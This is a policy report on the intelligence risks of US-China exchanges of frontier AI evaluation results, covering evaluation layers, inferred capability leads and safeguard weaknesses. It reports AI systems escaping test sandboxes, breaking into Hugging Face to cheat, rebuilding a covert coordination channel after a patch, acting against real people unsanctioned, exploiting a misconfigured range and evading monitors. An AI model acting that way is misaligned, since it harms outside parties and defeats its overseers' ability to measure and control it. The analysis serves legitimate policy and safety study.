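# Confidentiality and intelligence risks of sharing frontier AI evaluation results between rival powers

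## What an AI evaluation produces, and why rivals might exchange the results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into a computer network or copying itself to other machines and running there without human help. Companies run these tests on their frontier models, which are the most capable current general-purpose models. Governments also run them, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. In 2026 the United States and China renewed the talks on AI risk that they had begun under President Biden, and the talks now include how each side tests its models.

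A government that wants to warn a rival about a danger it has found must decide how much to disclose. More detail helps the rival check the warning and act on it, but also reveals how advanced the first country's AI is and where its systems are weak. How serious this trade-off is depends on what the warning contains, which depends on how the test works.

### How an evaluation runs

Testers first choose a threat, which consists of a harmful outcome and an actor who might cause it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The primer compares an actor's existing money, skill, equipment and access to a ladder, and the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor to a gate. AI adds rungs to the ladder. A state laboratory starts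 higher up than an amateur, so the same model can create very different risks in their hands. Suppose a government worries that a criminal gang with ordinary computer skills could use a model to take over an electricity company's office network.

The testers then need tasks that stand in for the threat, because they cannot responsibly let a model attack a real power company. They might write forty exercises, some on finding software flaws and some on moving between machines unnoticed, and then build a simulated company network for the model to break into from start to finish. CSIS points out that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. The choice of task can also determine the result, as CSIS's biology examples show. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus,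 compared with people who had only the internet. But in a 153-person trial in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

Then the testers try to get the model's best performance out of it, a process called elicitation. It covers the prompts, software tools, extra training and computing time that the testers allow. A model that fails an exercise when someone simply asks it to try may succeed with a command line, a way of keeping notes and several hours to work. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

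Scoring also involves choices. Suppose the model in the invented case solves 22 of the 40 exercises and completes the full simulated intrusion in 3 of 10 attempts. Its success rate for a single attempt is 30%, but a gang could try more than once. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The 30% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts. At the usual 95% level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%.

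The testers compare the score with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer or government has said in advance that it will act. If the threshold in the invented case is "completes the intrusion at least half the time", the model scores below it with one attempt and well above it with five. Testers should also compare the result with what the gang could have done without the model. CSIS centres its advice on this comparison. It says testers should ask what risk the model adds to the tools an actor already has, which bottleneck it removes, which physical and human obstacles remain, and whether the same ability would also help defenders.

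The last product is a verdict, usually a sentence or two, on whether the model has crossed the threshold and how confident the evaluators are. It applies to one model, tested in one way, on one date. It also goes out of date quickly, at least in cyber security, where UK AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of task models can complete on their own was doubling every few months.

A test can go wrong in ways that a rival would want to know about. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, they took information there that helped them cheat on the test, which spoiled the measurement. If the models had broken into a foreign government's systems instead, that government might not have taken the intrusion for an accident.

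### The layers of a finding

People speak of "sharing results" as though a result were one thing. An evaluation leaves behind at least eight kinds of information, and a government can pass on some of them while keeping the rest. The invented case looks like this:

| Layer | What the message would contain |
|---|---|
| That a test took place | "We tested our newest model for network attack in October." |
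| The verdict | "It has not crossed our threshold." |
| The score | 22 of 40 exercises; the full intrusion in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Results task by task | Nearly every exercise in finding software flaws solved, most of those in staying hidden failed |
| Transcripts | The full record of what the model wrote and which commands it ran, attempt by attempt |
| The elicitation method | The prompts, tools, extra training and computing time behind the 3 in 10 |
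| The task set | The forty exercises and the simulated network, with solutions |
| Weaknesses found in safeguards | A way of phrasing a request that gets the model to help with an attack that it should refuse |

The first five layers form a chain. Anyone who holds the transcripts can work out the result on each task, from those the score, and from the score and the threshold the verdict. These steps cannot be reversed, so a threshold report, which gives the verdict without the underlying scores, is the least a party can disclose while still sharing something about danger. An aggregate finding releases scores with less identifying detail by pooling several models or developers so that no single one stands out.

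The elicitation method and the task set are tools that the testers bring to the evaluation, and a government could share them without disclosing any results. In practice, transcripts reveal parts of both, because a full record of an attempt normally includes the text of the exercise and much of the instruction that the model received. A negotiator who agrees to send "just the logs" has therefore probably agreed to disclose part of the task set and the elicitation method as well.

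Testers usually find weaknesses in safeguards through a separate exercise, in which they attack the refusals and monitoring that a developer has put around a model. Each weakness they find can be used to misuse the model until someone fixes it, and people may already be using that model.

The layers of an evaluation result that are safe to send are hard to interpret without the more sensitive ones. A finding that a threshold was "not crossed" means little to a recipient who does not know what the threshold was or how hard the testers tried. CSIS faces the same problem within one country. It wants developers to disclose enough about methods and limitations for outsiders to audit the work, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse or expose intellectual property. Rivals have less room for that compromise because the auditor is also a competitor.

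### What an exchange could achieve

The clearest reason for rivals to exchange results is to warn each other. If a model in one country learns to break out of its test environment, laboratories in the other will probably face the same problem soon, and a warning would let them strengthen their safeguards first. The warning only has to describe the type of model, what it did and perhaps what would have stopped it. It can leave out the model's score. The shared interest is most obvious when the danger comes from third parties, such as criminals using a model to attack banks, or from the AI systems themselves. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cyber security, even amid accusations of AI theft.

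An exchange might also give the two governments a shared view of the risk. If one believes that models are close to helping amateurs make pathogens and the other thinks this fanciful, they will not agree on any precaution, however good their relations. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of AI worldwide"), a 2026 commentary in China Economic Net, named shared experience and joint assessment as ways for the two countries to reduce misjudgement. Joint assessment would require sharing some of the deeper layers, because each side would need the other's scores and enough detail about elicitation to interpret them.

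A government that cannot see what its rival has found must guess, and it has good reason to assume the worst. This is most dangerous during an incident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom AFP quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not mounting a deliberate attack. If the country at fault had earlier reported, truthfully, that its models sometimes escape from tests, its claim that the incident was an accident would be easier to believe, although an accurate report can also confirm the rival's fears.

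A more modest aim is to make thresholds mean the same thing on both sides. In the invented case, a country that counts single attempts reports "not crossed", and a country that allows five attempts reports "crossed", about the same model. Any agreement that depends on thresholds would fail because of that difference or, worse, would appear to work. Agreeing on definitions requires neither side to reveal a result, which probably makes it the least risky of these aims. Shared definitions would also matter for proposals like Gilad Abiri's. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next, Abiri argued that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries imposed the same duty before release, they would need to interpret the tests that trigger it in the same way.

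Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that one reason for talks on AI safety is the valuable insight they give Washington into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably reason the same way about the United States. An exchange that both sides value partly for intelligence can still reduce danger, but each side will shape its contributions with that in mind.

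### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. AsiaOne reported that the delegations would establish a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The timing was partly due to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had exposed serious software vulnerabilities and led banks to rush to repair their systems. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC on 14 May that he did not think the two sides would be discussing AI at all if China were in the lead.

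The first exchange under that agreement took place alongside trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and the proposals that Lim and Kok described included a system for the two sides to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Four days later, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two teams had held their first dialogue on AI under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations. Economic officials are therefore in charge on both sides. That may suit a dialogue about general risks, but it is less obvious that they could judge a test result if they received one.

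Trump and Xi formalized the arrangement during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), was the same in substance but used the ordinary term. Neither text defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what kind of notification each side would give.

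Trump then publicly limited how far this would go, telling reporters on 26 September, "I'm not looking to open it up," as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By his estimate, the United States was ahead by a year or more, and he thought a country in the lead does not open its work to the one behind. He also said that China wanted to stop American progress.

Bessent's speech of 10 November went further on testing than any earlier statement. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the dialogue as a guard against shared risks and against misunderstanding "between our two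 systems". The Chinese broadcaster Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) described the testing item as an exchange of *guifan*, a word closer to "norms" or "specifications" than to "best practices". The difference may be only a matter of translation, but both sides could later have to meet a specification.

The two American statements need not conflict. Best practices concern the elicitation method and the task set, or something more general than either, and a government can describe how it tests without saying what it found. On that reading, Washington would discuss procedure and keep its results private, although disclosing some testing methods carries risks too. An exchange of results remains a possible next step, but none of the official statements quoted here commits either government to one.

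Beijing presents the dialogue as part of a wider relationship. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The commentary in China Economic Net tied safety cooperation to broader technical cooperation and criticised countries that build technology and trade barriers. The American account differs on this point. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum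 in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, said that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. This fairly describes what American officials have said. On 20 November, Trump spoke of setting safeguards together with China and added, "Whoever wins SI wins."

The only specific AI understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen concerned military use. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and in the same interview he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks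 included the understanding. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI in general terms. This is a weak precedent for exchanging test results, since the two sides did not jointly put even this broad principle in writing.

It is uncertain whether the November round happened. Some reporters took the Shenzhen meeting to be the exchange the White House had promised. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave a separate date, 27 November, and described teams from both countries settling the agenda and the participants under the trade mechanism. On 24 November, after the presidents had gone home, Caixin was still listing the next dialogue as a November event, which fits the later date better. When a Bloomberg reporter had asked about the timing in October, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.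 By early December, there seems to have been no public report that the 27 November meeting took place, or of anything the two sides exchanged there.

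## Working out what a rival could learn from a result

If one delegation hands over a test result, analysts on the other side will study the danger it describes, but they will also try to learn how capable the sender's models are, where its research is heading and what they could attack. In Washington, CAISI may both receive the result and analyze it. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, says CAISI's tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition in AI.

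### Capability level

Governments plan in months, so an analyst will want to convert the gap between two scores into a lead in months. The simplest way is to divide the gap by how fast the best score rises. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. If the best score on that index rises by about 15 points a year, a 5-point gap is a lead of about four months.

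Task horizons need a slightly different sum because they grow by doubling. A task horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The lead is then:

lead in months = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon ÷ shorter horizon)

If horizons double every four months, a horizon twice as long as the rival's means a lead of four months, and one three times as long means a lead of a little over six. The recipient knows its own horizon, so it can work out the gap from the one number it receives, while a sender that gets nothing back cannot.

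The other way is to find an older model that scored the same and count the months between the two release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this to two Chinese models whose trained parameters anyone can download, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI looked at the same models with a broader set of tests, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The resulting leads do not agree:

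| Chinese model | Test | Closest earlier US model | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all capabilities | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, a simulated network attack | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
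| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all capabilities | none named | about 8 months |

Two government institutes made these estimates, and they could run the models as often as they liked. An analyst who has only a single test score, supplied by a rival, should expect an error at least as large.

Both methods assume that the two sides ran the same test with the same effort. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, to compare models over time. Without that limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A government that compared its own unlimited result with a rival's limited one could wrongly conclude that it was ahead.

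The first method also works only if progress is steady. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. A horizon twice the rival's therefore implied a lead of 8 months under the first estimate and less than 5 under the second. Two models released that spring exceeded both trends. UK AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

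Tests also can't measure ability beyond their hardest tasks. The longest task in the same suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. From a score near the top of a test, a rival can therefore work out the minimum size of the other side's lead, but not the maximum.

Release dates are also a weak basis for estimating a lead, since a developer may have had a model for months before releasing it. Even a correct estimate only measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. The follower may need more or less time than that to catch up, depending on its chips and how much it can copy.

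UK AISI's best-known network test, "The Last Ones", illustrates how much a rival could still learn despite these problems. It simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

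A rival can estimate a model's true completion rate only roughly from ten attempts. As in the invented case of the power company, three successes in ten fit a true rate from about 7% to about 65%. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 times in 10, which fits a rate from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap too much for completions on this test alone to establish that the later version was better. Smaller differences mean even less. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two completions in ten and UK AISI's May post gave it three, but an analyst should draw the same conclusion from either.

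A sender can make its model's level of ability harder to estimate by running few attempts, but even one completion proves that the ability exists. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same simulated attack, and it finished once in ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes from that one success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

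Failures prove much less than successes. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. Mythos Preview at first failed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. The result therefore revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts.

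Even a success needs checking, because the model may have reached the goal by a route the testers did not intend. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The problem with its hardest range, "Zero Energy", was a misconfigured router, which gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the network as having stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A rival that received only the score would not know about the router and would overestimate what the models had done.

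A rival could also underestimate a model from its results. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported that UK AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", since more computing time or a human guide might have improved them.

An average number of steps is more informative than a completion rate because it reflects how far every attempt got. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but its average of 16 steps out of 32 shows that it got about halfway. An analyst can also combine the two figures to estimate how far failed attempts got on average. If a finished run counts as 32 steps, Mythos Preview's ten attempts totalled about 220 steps, including 96 from its three completions, so the other seven averaged about 18. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps with one completion, so its nine failures averaged about 15, only two or three steps fewer than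 Mythos Preview's. A sender that releases both an average and a completion rate therefore also reveals the average for failed attempts, even if it didn't intend to.

Results for each step would show where a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. UK AISI cautions that a model may stall like this either because it lacks a skill the step requires or because it can't keep a long plan going. The recipient would have to know which before it could exploit the finding, but it would know which step to investigate.

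The joint test of Kimi K3 included a clearer case. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, presents 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and records how far a model gets towards turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, which suggests moderate ability, but it did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, for any of the flaws. The strongest American models reached that stage for 20 flaws on average. This breakdown would reassure someone defending a network against Kimi K3, but it would also give Moonshot a useful list of what to work on.

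A military planner could also use the cost of simulated attacks to work out how many real ones a given budget would buy, at least against similar networks. Help Net Security reports that the median Zero Energy run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators tend to treat cost as a technical detail, and a sender might include it without much thought.

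### Research direction

A finding can reveal where a country's research is heading even if it contains no scores. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its upcoming models. Readers learned that the model existed, that it was called Astra, that it had advanced in software work and cyber security, and that the tests had taken place in the previous few days. OpenAI chose to publish this as a warning. If it had sent the same statement privately to a foreign government, that government would have known about an unreleased American model before anyone else outside the company.

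For this reason, the date of a disclosure can matter as much as its content. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the two institutes' information by how freely they should share it with partner institutes abroad. She placed test results shared before a model's release in the most restricted group, partly because a geopolitical competitor could use them to erode the sender's technological lead. She placed the same results, if shared after release, in a middle group where the decision to share would be made case by case.

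The choice of domains reveals a government's priorities. If a government sends detailed results on biology and nothing on cyber security, the recipient may infer that it has no cyber results or that it is withholding them. A standard form makes this worse because both sides will notice an empty box. The two sides can partly remedy this by agreeing in advance on a short list of domains that both will report on and excluding all others by rule, so that an omission has no particular meaning.

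Details of elicitation may be more useful to a rival than the result itself, because they indicate which investments improved performance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run used 73.1 million tokens, nearly thirty times the limit that UK AISI sets on its short tasks. During the runs, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and repaired their own tools. A laboratory that had been stopping its agents after a few million tokens would learn from this that it was stopping them too early. Thurnherr similarly argues that leaked results in general can steer competitors towards research they had not thought promising.

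Transcripts reveal even more. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which an agent inside one of AISI's test environments identified the institute, inferred an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A foreign analyst who read the transcript of such a session would learn the same things.

Some inferences about research are much weaker than they sound. The Decoder suggested in the headline of *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, might explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. It may, but a low score on 41 tasks is also what one would expect if Moonshot had spent less effort on that skill, and an analyst could not tell from the score which explanation is right. An analyst who already suspected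 copying would probably take the result as confirmation.

A rival may learn less from published results than it appears. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 essay, argues that the people pushing AI forward already have a good intuitive sense of what models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. It points out that within about two months of GPT-3's release, several groups independently found that models do better when they reason step by step. A detailed account of models' limits would not have sped up that discovery by much. The essay offers what it calls a wild guess that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

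The essay weighs publication against the risk of AI takeover and does not cover rivalry between states. It also concedes that understanding limitations better could help researchers make progress. Still, its main point seems right for a rival's leading laboratories, which can probably guess most of what they would learn from a score. The point does not apply to a rival's ministries and intelligence services, which are outsiders in the essay's sense and would learn the most. It also does not hold when the sender has done something that no laboratory on the other side has managed, because then even the experts can only guess whether it is possible.

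### Weaknesses

A recipient needs a long time to make use of a capability score. It has to compare the score with its own results, assume a rate of progress, decide on a policy and then buy chips or train models. But anyone with access to a model can use a working method for getting past its safeguards on the day they receive it.

The weaker side has the most to gain from a method for getting past a model's safeguards, because it could then use a model it cannot yet build. UK AISI switched off the safeguards on both Astra models before it ran Zero Energy, so the results show roughly what capability an attacker would have after getting past them. A government that shared both the score and the method would give its rival that capability as well as an estimate of how useful it is.

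A repair may never reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. UK AISI notes that the developer cannot withdraw those copies and that users can remove the safeguards. In such cases, keeping a test result confidential may protect little. The two institutes publicly reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the joint test.

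A containment failure, in which a model gets out of its test environment, reveals information about the laboratory as well as the model, such as which barriers failed and how long the staff took to notice. Thurnherr puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies in her most restricted group because they could spread knowledge of the companies' vulnerabilities and make it easier to steal a model. She says less detailed versions might be shareable.

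Developers can wait to share a result until they have fixed the fault it reveals, but they can be wrong about whether the fix worked. Weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat on their tasks. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt the channel they used to coordinate, and they later used it during the break-in. If OpenAI had told a foreign government about the first episode in the belief that it was resolved, it would have revealed a weakness that still existed.

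Government testers have the same problem. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A rival would be more interested in the remaining work, because it could reveal weaknesses that had not yet been fixed.

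A warning that describes only the kind of failure and what stopped it avoids most of this exposure, because the recipient rarely needs the exact input or the name of the system that failed. If a weakness affects both countries' models and neither has a remedy, there is a stronger case for sharing more detail, but each side is also more tempted to exploit what it receives.

### Which layers expose the most

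The table below ranks the eight layers of a finding from least to most revealing. It assumes the model has already been released.

| Layer | Capability level | Research direction | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Almost nothing | The domain under test | Nothing |
| The verdict | Above or below one line | The domain under test | Almost nothing |
| The score | A lead in months, with a wide margin of error | Little more | Little |
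| The task set | The level of ability the testers expected | The threats the sender worries about | Threats the sender does not test for |
| Results task by task | Where the ability begins and ends | Skills that training has improved | Tasks on which the model still fails |
| The elicitation method | The effort behind the score | Tools and training that pay off | How the testers could have missed something |
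| Transcripts | Nearly everything above | Much of the method | Details of staff and systems |
| Weaknesses found in safeguards | Little | Little | A means of misuse that works at once |

The order of the rows is a judgement, and the middle is debatable. Task-by-task results can be fairly harmless for a released model that outsiders have already examined in detail. For instance, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) publicly reported that the model scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, despite a sharp rise in overall cyber capability. A rival that saw such a result for an unreleased model would learn which defences it could still rely on. Every row reveals more when the model is unreleased, since even the first discloses that the model exists.

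Thurnherr's groups broadly support the two ends of this order. She would freely share evaluation standards and definitions of an incident, but hold back detailed incident reports. However, she was writing about sharing between partner institutes, where the main danger is a leak that reaches a competitor, whereas here the recipient is the competitor. A sender should therefore withhold the detailed methods and results that she would decide on case by case, unless it has a specific reason to share them.

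### When the leader shares and when the follower shares

The same layer exposes different things depending on who sends it. In the joint test, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 averaged 17. If both figures had been secret and the United States had disclosed its own, Chinese laboratories would have learned that a model can complete nearly the whole attack on average, and that their own approach had not run into a general limit. They could then have invested with more confidence.

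If China disclosed a score of 17 steps, American laboratories would learn how long their lead was, but almost nothing about what AI can do, because their own earlier models had already got that far. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps, and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the lag on this one test is about five months. UK AISI describes such a gap as time for defenders to prepare, which is a benign use of the number. The country that is behind has to consider less benign uses, and disclosing its result also removes any chance of bluffing about its position.

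A follower therefore risks most when its result is surprising. The leader probably assumes already that the follower is well behind, so a low score reveals little, but a score close to the frontier reveals that the lead has almost gone. The leader's most sensitive findings, by contrast, are first successes, because nobody on the other side has yet had reason to believe they were possible.

Findings about weaknesses are also unequal in value. A way past the leader's safeguards is more useful than a way past the follower's, because it gives access to a stronger model. Findings about containment failures are closer to equal in value, since either side could use a description of the other's laboratory security to break in.

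The size of a country's lead can vary by domain. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American frontier overall but only about four months behind on cyber security. A country could also be ahead in one domain and behind in another, and it would then have to work out separately what a rival could learn from each finding in the same exchange.

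## Subtracting what the rival can already find out

A rival often knows much of a finding's content already, because developers, government institutes and journalists have published it. The sender should therefore estimate the finding's marginal intelligence value, which is how much better a decision the rival could make with the finding than with only what it could learn from other sources.

### A worked case

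Suppose a rival must decide whether to harden its networks against attacks run by AI. Hardening costs 30. Without hardening, the rival loses 100 if the other country's newest model has crossed the threshold for network attack, and nothing if it has not. From public evidence, the rival puts the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 70%.

Doing nothing would cost the rival 70 on average, so it hardens at a cost of 30. If it knew for certain whether the model had crossed the threshold, it would harden only when the model had, at an average cost of 21. Certain knowledge is therefore worth 9. Now suppose the developer publishes test results that raise the rival's estimate from 70% to 98%. The rival still hardens, and certain knowledge would cut its average cost only from 30 to 29.4. Publication has reduced the secret's value from 9 to 0.6, a drop of more than nine-tenths.

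Other starting estimates give different results:

| Rival's estimate from public evidence | Best choice without the finding | Average cost without it | Average cost with certain knowledge | Value of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do nothing | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 30% | Either | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 70% | Harden | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 98% | Harden | 30 | 29.4 | 0.6 |

If p is the rival's estimate, an official answer is worth 70 × p up to 30%, and 30 × (1 − p) above that. Its value peaks at 30%, where the rival is undecided, so a partial leak can make a secret more valuable. If rumours moved the rival from 5% to 30%, an official answer would be worth six times as much.

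If the rival already thinks a crossing is 70% likely, it will harden without the finding. The finding therefore helps only if it is "not crossed" and the rival believes it, which saves the rival 30. If the rival thinks the sender would hide a crossing more than about 18% of the time, it does better to harden regardless of the message, and the finding is worth nothing.

A single finding can also affect several decisions. One that leads a rival to harden its networks might also lead it to pay for a larger training run. The sender has to do the calculation separately for each decision, because it may want to help with the first and not the second. Nobody could estimate these numbers precisely for a real government, but even a rough attempt requires the sender to write down what the rival already believes, which takes a good deal of reading for a prominent American model.

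### The public record on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because it is dangerous and unusually well documented. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and it issued its warning the next day. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company now rated the model "critical", the first time it had given a model that rating for cyber security. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with a system card, a document describing the model's tests, results and safeguards.

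OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether the model crossed the critical threshold and also defines that threshold. A model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A foreign analyst can therefore learn what crossing the threshold means, which a report of the result alone would not reveal.

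The card also covers most of the deeper layers of a finding. The table below combines the card's contents with what outside testers had published by early December.

| Layer | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Known four weeks before release | Any tests that nobody has announced |
| The verdict | Critical in cyber security; below OpenAI's provisional lines for critical biological ability | Any confidential government verdict |
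| The score | Results on more than a dozen benchmarks | Scores from any classified tests |
| Results task by task | Success rates by type of target and by skill | Names of the products the model broke into |
| Transcripts | A few excerpts | Nearly everything |
| The elicitation method | Tools, effort setting and number of helper agents for the hardest tests | Full prompts, and how OpenAI trained versions that do not refuse |
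| The task set | Four public cyber benchmarks | OpenAI's internal tests |
| Weaknesses found in safeguards | Gaps in monitoring | Working ways past the refusals |

Some of these details are specific. In one set of 22 challenges, Astra broke four of five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of fourteen file parsers and one of three network proxies, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke only one target. In another test, OpenAI's experts told the model to attack a widely used browser without giving it further ideas. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI adds that the model ran at its highest effort setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, so a rival laboratory already knows roughly how much effort the result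 took.

The record also includes weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to commit sabotage, and that it is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. The system card names an interface that OpenAI's new monitoring for misaligned behaviour does not cover.

A rival can't take every published score at face value. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored 32%, but OpenAI warns that Astra's score may be too high because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled instead. Both scores are still public, so Beijing would learn nothing from a private message from Washington repeating them.

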